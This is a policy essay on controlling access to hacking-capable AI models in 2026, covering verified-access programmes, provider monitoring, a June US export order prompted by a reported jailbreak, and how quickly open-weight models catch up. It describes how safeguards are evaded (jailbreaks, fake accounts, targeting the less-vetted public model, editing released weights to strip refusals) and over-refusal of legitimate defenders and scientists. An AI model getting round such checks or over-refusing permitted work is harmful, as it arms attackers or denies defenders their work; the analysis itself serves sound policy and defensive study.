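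Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute suggest how much these safeguards are holding back. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

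In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This is unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier Astra, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's experts reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser. Both findings could be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the evaluators chose different targets.

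The institute also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. The result therefore gives a rough idea of what someone could do after defeating those safeguards or misusing vetted access, not what an ordinary customer can do. Few people could have broken into a network like Zero Energy by themselves, but with the safeguards off, almost anyone could afford the remaining cost.

### Promote, manage or deny

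A developer with such a model can still choose among several policies that give defenders more of an advantage than attackers, an approach security researchers call differential access. For low-risk capabilities, the developer can promote access by opening the model to everyone and helping defenders adopt it. For riskier ones, it can manage access by checking who the users are and controlling what each may do. For the most dangerous, it can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few carefully vetted defenders.

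Even the strictest policy makes some exceptions for defenders, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use a slightly less advanced one. If defenders had nothing comparable, the restriction would leave them worse off. Whether a defender should get access depends on how dangerous the capability is, how securely the defender can handle it, and how many other people rely on that defender. A software supplier may deserve access before a small business does, because its fixes protect all its customers.

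Anthropic now follows all three policies with one family of models. Anyone can use Fable for everyday security work, and its Cyber Verification Program manages riskier uses. The highest of the programme's three levels comes close to denial by default. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the levels, which replaced a single one in October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
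|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None |

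The US government helps review every application for the top level. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and name the work they cannot do at the level below. Running a power company does not by itself qualify an applicant, since most of a power company's security work falls under Defense Access.

Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Requests with "stated malicious intent" are also forbidden, though few attackers will reveal their intent. Approval changes only the safeguards on security work, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. The model may still refuse work that approved users have permission to do.

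### What the checks can establish

An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the security work they do.

Red Team Access requires more. A company's own testing team must name its leader, prove that the company has a security programme, and show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or published research. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference.

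These requirements would keep out most impostors, but a group could start a real testing firm and wait. The evidence mainly shows that applicants are who they claim to be and can break into computers. It reveals little about their intentions, so a skilled tester with a grudge would pass easily.

Anthropic also relies on applicants to attest that they carry out background checks on staff and use secure devices, and on a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. American DNA suppliers used to vouch for themselves similarly, but the White House has now moved to outside checks. Anthropic asks for links to public registers where it can, but any company would struggle to confirm permission for every test its customers carry out.

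The faster Anthropic approves applicants, the less deeply it can review them. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, when the program had only one level of access. In a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one customer that basic penetration testing would "no longer be blocked by default". That work now requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. Quick approval helps defenders who are under attack, and two days is a reasonable target for the lowest level, but it would be worrying if demand pushed Anthropic to review applications for the higher levels as quickly.

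Limiting the number of users lowers the chance of approving a dangerous one. Suppose that one approved user in 100,000 would misuse the access, a rate chosen only for illustration. If the 200 organisations in Glasswing had 20 users each, the chance of even one dangerous user would be about 4%. If the programme grew to 10,000 organisations with 25 to 75 users each, it would probably contain between two and eight. Anthropic wants to reach as many defenders as it safely can, but each expansion makes it more likely that at least one approved user will misuse the access, even if the vetting gets no worse.

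### The comparison with banks

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton compares the Cyber Verification Program with the rules used by banks, which also have to find a few criminals among millions of honest customers. Banks first verify a customer's identity, then establish what is normal for that customer so that they can notice changes. Anthropic's passport check resembles the first step, and the description of an applicant's work could serve the second. A firm that usually tests shopping websites should attract attention if it suddenly takes an interest in hospital equipment.

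The comparison with banks is useful because it puts less weight on the first check. A bank doesn't expect to recognise a money launderer when he opens an account.

Helton notes that American law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with the money, and did not accept "willful blindness" as a defence. Liability is much less settled when a criminal uses an AI model. Banks also follow common legal rules, whereas each AI company writes its own rules for verified access and enforces them at its own expense. A customer whom one developer removes can try another, unless the first developer warns others.

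### What a hosted service can do that a gun shop cannot

An AI company runs the model on its own computers or a partner's, so it can inspect a customer's requests as they come in, whereas a gun shop can't see what a customer does with a gun after he takes it home. Shevlane saw this kind of monitoring as a main advantage of offering access through an interface, and the programmes of 2026 put it into practice.

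A hosted service can withdraw access at once. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a customer's access at any time, whereas British police had to collect Jake Davison's shotgun and later returned it. A provider can also reduce access without ending it, as OpenAI did by training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

Changing the rules is just as easy. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login, even for customers already approved. By contrast, a government that tightened gun storage rules would have to persuade or inspect every owner, and Australia needed a national buyback to recover guns it had once allowed.

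Monitoring matters most for people who keep trying to get round the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with known kinds of jailbreak, Astra itself refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a user makes repeated attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success. After ten, the user has a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But if each refusal carries a 20% chance that OpenAI will permanently remove the user, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 32%, even with no limit on attempts. OpenAI's separate classifiers should reduce that chance further.

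That calculation assumes that a removed user cannot simply return. Returning would be difficult for verified users, because a ban can apply to their passport or company, but it may be easy for users of ordinary accounts. Anthropic reports that people copying the abilities of advanced models have used thousands of fake accounts. This is a weakness in selling one model under two names. A dangerous user does not have to apply for Mythos and show a passport, because Fable has the same abilities behind safeguards, which he can attack from an account that requires much less information about him. The vetting is therefore useful only as long as nobody finds a critical jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic says that neither its own tests nor those by outside organisations have found one for Fable 5.1.

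Monitoring also has to be fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in took less than a working day, so a reviewer who read a warning the next morning would be too late. Automatic systems can stop a task immediately, but they make the mistakes that already frustrate defenders. After Anthropic closes a user's account, that person still has whatever the model already produced, including any working exploits.

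Customers have good reason to resist monitoring. Records of a penetration test describe weaknesses that the owner may not have fixed, so anyone who stole the records could exploit those weaknesses. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it keep their data, but organisations can get an exemption for internal work. It is also preparing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and by default leaves human review to the customer. A company could still use this system to catch a rogue employee, but it would help much less if the company itself were misusing the model.

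### Giving people the result without the model

Anthropic partly addresses both weak vetting and weak monitoring by giving customers the model's work without letting them prompt it directly. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Security companies are also building Mythos into their own tools. A customer of such a tool might receive a patch but could not ask the model to write an exploit.

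Similarly, a hospital nurse gives a patient an injection but keeps the bottle, so the patient gets the benefit and has little to misuse or resell. This approach could reach many defenders who would never pass a strict review, and it requires fewer judgements about people's motives.

It does not remove the danger entirely. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it. Much of the world's software is open source, so a person could copy a program that thousands of companies use and scan it for flaws as if it were his own. He would still have to write the exploit, which is more likely to stop a beginner than an expert.

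Anthropic restricts how outside companies can use Claude to serve customers, because one approved firm could otherwise give thousands of unchecked people access to the model. An approved security firm can use Claude in its work for clients if its own staff run the model and check the results. It can also apply to sell a product that gives customers only fixed kinds of output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers give the model their own instructions, and it can remove a firm that serves customers without permission.

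### Biology

Fable's safeguards also cover biology and chemistry, and researchers objected as soon as they found out, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery, but an older model would answer some of the questions that work involves. Anthropic has since made the biology safeguards more precise, and they now interrupt harmless questions about medicine and basic biology 85% less often than at launch. Requests about life sciences research and development still go to a weaker model.

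In August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). That month it also published protein research done with Mythos. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* noted that the company's most capable model was blocking similar research tasks for other people, so biologists with the new subscriptions could not use that model for this kind of work.

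The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to fix this by giving professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research, while keeping the restrictions on other subjects. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it announced the model. It planned to admit more scientists, but at that point only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The announcement doesn't list the evidence biologists must provide, so outsiders cannot judge the vetting as they can for security work.

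OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is also narrow. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. A university with a biosafety office has a much better chance of meeting these conditions than a start-up with three employees.

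The research these users lose could be valuable. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, a common early step in making a drug. Outside laboratories tested the designs and nearly half worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. Scientists without access can still use Anthropic's weaker models, so they lose only the extra capability Mythos provides.

The biological danger is less certain. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 did not reach the company's next level of biological risk, but Anthropic still applied the same restrictions as it had to Mythos 5. That is defensible because Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5.

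The best argument for Glasswing also doesn't apply to biology, where, as Amodei warned, defenders have much less hope of keeping pace with attackers than in computer security. Restricting access to security tools can give defenders useful time even if the restriction lasts only months. A restriction on dangerous biology would probably have to last for years to help them as much.

### Defenders left outside

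Verified access may most disadvantage organisations that are hard to protect and badly equipped to apply. A small hospital or town council could be an easy target, but it may lack the required security controls, and its few IT staff may not have time to apply. Larger organisations meet the conditions more easily, partly because they are already better defended. Giving them the strongest tools first can still be right if they make widely used software, but it does little for a hospital running an old system that nobody updates.

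Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Nearly all of them will have to rely on general models, security products and older defences, so Anthropic's plan to put Mythos inside products they already buy is more promising than asking each to pass a review. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

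Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models have refused a large share of requests from many well-qualified defenders. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted and might even interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Attackers who use other models or their own tools avoid these interruptions.

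A European electricity company that wants Specialized Access must pass a review that involves the US government, which also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. Some companies may not want that government to know which of their systems they think need testing.

Verified access gives AI companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that a security firm's competitive position used to depend largely on its staff, data and equipment, and now also depends on which models it may use. Shevlane responded to such worries by suggesting that governments could set the rules, but the companies still set them for most applicants. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion". A refused applicant may try again after seven days, but the programme's published rules mention no appeal to anyone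 outside the company.

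## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government briefly overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use the company's best models. It did so through export controls, the kind of law that once kept strong encryption from foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of such powers against a particular AI model.

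### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a few vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

On Friday evening the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. The company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

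Two days later, more than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. They warned that it could end up helping America's adversaries, as ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, including federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra safeguard.

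### How a prompt became an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes rules about which goods and technologies need an export licence. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private letter, known as an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China, but describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

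Under American law, a company in California that shows controlled technology to a visiting French engineer has exported it to France, even if the technology never leaves the country. This is known as a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, so the order allowed a French citizen with a green card to use Fable, but not a French student on a visa.

It is much less clear that using an AI model counts as receiving its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that someone who sends Fable a question never sees the model's parameters or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives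 passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. But the same regulations exempt finished computer programs from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program to its source code.

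A better argument is that some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that the law could cover answers containing information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the models from giving such answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

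An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the department's powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### What Amazon found

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

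David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

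In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he did not explain what made the risk unacceptable. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

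Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, the company called the jailbreak narrow and said officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

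These results come from an interested party, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as "not cutting-edge". If so, Chinese intelligence officers barred from Fable could get the same help from a Chinese model, at least with these flaws.

The government had a stronger argument about future jailbreaks. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced officials that someone would soon get past the safeguards to Fable's more dangerous abilities. A jailbreak found within three days of release is some evidence for that. But Anthropic, two governments and outside testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Amazon's report was a good reason to retest Fable urgently but a weak reason to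 withdraw it worldwide.

The order is easier to understand if Anthropic did refuse to cooperate. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The report supports part of Sacks's account, though a company might reasonably resist if it had seen no written evidence.

### Foreigners and attackers

Vetting people by nationality is very crude. The Oklahoma City bomber was American and Breivik was Norwegian, so a nationality check in their own countries would have cleared both.

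Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff shows how little such a rule can achieve. One of its ratios is the share of misuses that a restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it blocks. A ratio of 1 means the restriction picks out dangerous users no better than chance. Suppose 80% of Fable's legitimate users were foreign nationals and 5% came from the countries of concern. The table gives the highest ratio each rule could reach if it caught every dangerous user, which is a generous assumption.

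| Who loses access | Legitimate users blocked | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nationals of the countries of concern | 5% | 20 |
| All foreign nationals | 80% | 1.25 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1 |

The regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, so it could have supported something like the restriction in the first row. His order took the form shown in the second row, but because Anthropic could not check nationality, the result was the one in the third row.

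Nationality is a better guide to foreign spies than to lone attackers, since most people who work for Chinese intelligence are presumably Chinese. But an intelligence service is unusually able to recruit an American or set up an American company. Even without such help, a foreigner could probably have got round a simple check. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the sign-up form did not ask for nationality and that commercial software easily disguises a user's location. Checking the passports of hundreds of millions of people would have caught more foreigners, but it would have been considerably more expensive and intrusive.

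The rule also shut out people whom Anthropic had good reason to trust. Rozenshtein notes that a bar on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's second letter exempted foreign staff at Anthropic and at the approved organisations. An Indian engineer at an approved power company, for example, could then use Mythos 5 because the government trusted her employer. Approving people by employer is closer to how Anthropic vets customers, and it makes more sense than excluding them by nationality.

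### How good a safeguard has to be

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. If the government withdrew every model with any known jailbreak, few would remain available. If 1,000 people tried to get round a model's safeguards, and each had an independent one in 200 chance of finding some minor weakness, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%. A popular model has far more than 1,000 people testing its limits.

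Anthropic therefore tries to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to detect and stop those that work. That is a reasonable aim for most misuse, but the difficulty of finding a jailbreak may protect people only until someone finds it. An expert can spend months on a jailbreak and then post it online for people with no skill to use. How quickly Anthropic can block a known jailbreak then matters as much as how hard it was to find.

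After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It asks four things about a jailbreak:

- how far it takes the user beyond what other available tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

The jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on the second. A common scale would help officials decide when to act, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in one that rates this jailbreak as minor.

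The first point also has a weakness, because comparing a jailbroken model with whatever else is available cannot show whether the danger from all the models together is tolerable. The same jailbreak would score lower once a careless competitor released an equally capable model without safeguards. The comparison is still the right one for deciding whether to withdraw a single model, since withdrawing it would achieve little if an equally capable one were available.

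The safeguard Anthropic added to Fable blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints after the relaunch that coding was more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. If attackers could already get the same help from weaker models, the new safeguard hardly hindered them, and nearly all of the burden fell on honest users.

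### A list without reasons

In late June, the administration had not publicly detailed how it was choosing the organisations that could use Mythos 5, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*. So a hospital left off the list could not tell whether officials had judged it unsafe or had never considered it. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

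Four members of Congress, two from each party, had sent him twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, and asked whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access. Kessler told the House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. Ordinary export licence applications, by contrast, are reviewed by the State, Defense and Energy departments.

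Because the government did not publish its reasons, it was also hard to rule out a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But officials also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its wider release, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

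There is a case for acting quickly and in private. A public warning about an unfixed jailbreak would send attackers looking for it, and months of consultation would be too slow for a model already in use. That justifies an emergency power, but only one with a time limit. For example, a law could let an emergency order last two weeks and then require the government to show its evidence to the company and a judge.

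Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed something similar days before the order, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's own programme for vetting customers does not fully meet that standard either, but a customer it refuses can still try OpenAI, whereas the US government can block access to every American supplier.

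### Rules since June

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that knows this may feel it has little choice about cooperating. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration still had not published its framework and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

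Congress has several proposals to put such powers into law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for developers. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that no bill had enough support. Trump opposed new restrictions, and the Speaker of the House said companies could regulate themselves.

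BIS issued a public rule on remote access in November, but it covers advanced chips, not models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres need a licence to use such chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule uses nationality much better than the June order does, because it names the countries and applies based on where a company is headquartered, not on individual users' passports. The licence requirement also applies to physical chips, which BIS clearly has the power to control.

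As of mid-November, only the House had passed the bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026). Until the bill becomes law, another order like June's would depend on the same disputed idea that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

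## Open-weight AI models and how long a restriction lasts

Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos in June 2026 because people could reach them only through its service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, so nobody can switch it off afterwards. By December the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the best restricted ones. Restricting an AI capability therefore mostly delays its spread, and Toner's adaptation buffer now lasts only months.

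### Why nobody can take a model back

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, so the developer cannot monitor requests, ban the user or fix a weak safeguard, as it could with a hosted model. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in its July analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that developers lose these options permanently when they release a model's weights. Deleting the original file doesn't help, because other people have copies and can share them.

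A released model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but that training is part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Many users would not need to change them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that this Chinese open model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused in ten tests of step-by-step exploit development.

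Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published that analysis, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open models.

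A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese company, says it removed hacking data before releasing the weights of its latest model. This is more promising than a refusal, because a user cannot unlock a skill the model never learned. But someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model to hack, and general programming skill is useful for hacking anyway.

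Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Copying, theft and rival developers

Capabilities also spread without published weights, for example through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

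A White House memorandum from April says that copies made this way do not match the full performance of the original. This is true of Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to NIST, it never produced the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the models best at hacking succeeded in 20 attempts on average. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mainly from Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. If so, safeguards that make a model refuse to help with hacking stop individual attackers and also deprive copiers of hacking answers to train on.

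That benefit may not last. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that distilled models are no longer always weaker than the models they copy, citing the hacking skills of the earlier GLM-5.1 as an example. A developer can also train a model in skills that the copied answers don't teach. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise finding them.

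One company's restriction lasts only until a less careful company develops a similarly capable model, which it may be able to do without copying anything. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) observed that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

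Theft could defeat a restriction sooner than open release, because a thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model would not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. However, a government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so theft is less likely than open release to help a lone attacker.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open model's score on a broad index of tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. By this measure, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

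Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That lead helps defenders only if developers let them use those models before release.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the smaller figure may understate the gap. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

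In July, AISI put open-weight models' lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) then reported that Moonshot's model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. If Moonshot did cut hacking data, Kimi still had enough skill to match a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for the public without strict safeguards.

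AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while open models have become more capable. A steady lag is therefore not reassuring. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one that can break into a network like Zero Energy could be available to anyone in the first half of 2027.

The measurements for biology are much weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an estimate by SaferAI, a safety organisation, that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on both hacking and biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

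| Ability | Date in 2026 | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | May | Average of the best | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall | July | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Overall | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Hacking | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 months | AISI |
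| Biology | August | GLM-5.2 | "a few months" | The Next Web |

Open models probably now have greater general ability than the mid-2025 models that Hong and colleagues gave to novices in a laboratory. Those models gave the novices little measurable help, which is reassuring about what anyone could download by mid-2026 but is not evidence about what will be available in 2027.

### Falling costs

Once the lag has passed and attackers can get a capability, its cost determines how many of them can afford to use it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

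Open models are often cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Hardware needs are also falling. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year. Someone who runs a model at home does not have to rent computing from a company that might notice what it is for.

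### Ten thousand flaws

Suppose a restricted model finds 10,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 1,000 a month. After six months, someone releases an open-weight model that can find the same flaws. Defenders have fixed 6,000 by then, and attackers can use the new model to look for the other 4,000.

The table shows how many flaws defenders would fix in time with other lags and repair rates.

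| Flaws fixed each month | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Doubling the repair rate helps as much as doubling the lag. A developer has little control over the lag, which depends on its competitors, but governments and companies can pay for more repairs. At 1,000 repairs a month, Z.ai's two-week delay would give enough time to repair about 500 flaws.

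Counting only the flaws repaired during the delay understates its benefit, because attackers also have less time to exploit the rest. If attackers had the model from the first day, each of the 10,000 flaws would be exposed for five months on average. After a six-month delay, the remaining 4,000 flaws would be exposed for an average of two months, an 84% reduction in total exposure. If defenders fixed only 100 flaws a month, the same delay would reduce total exposure by 12%.

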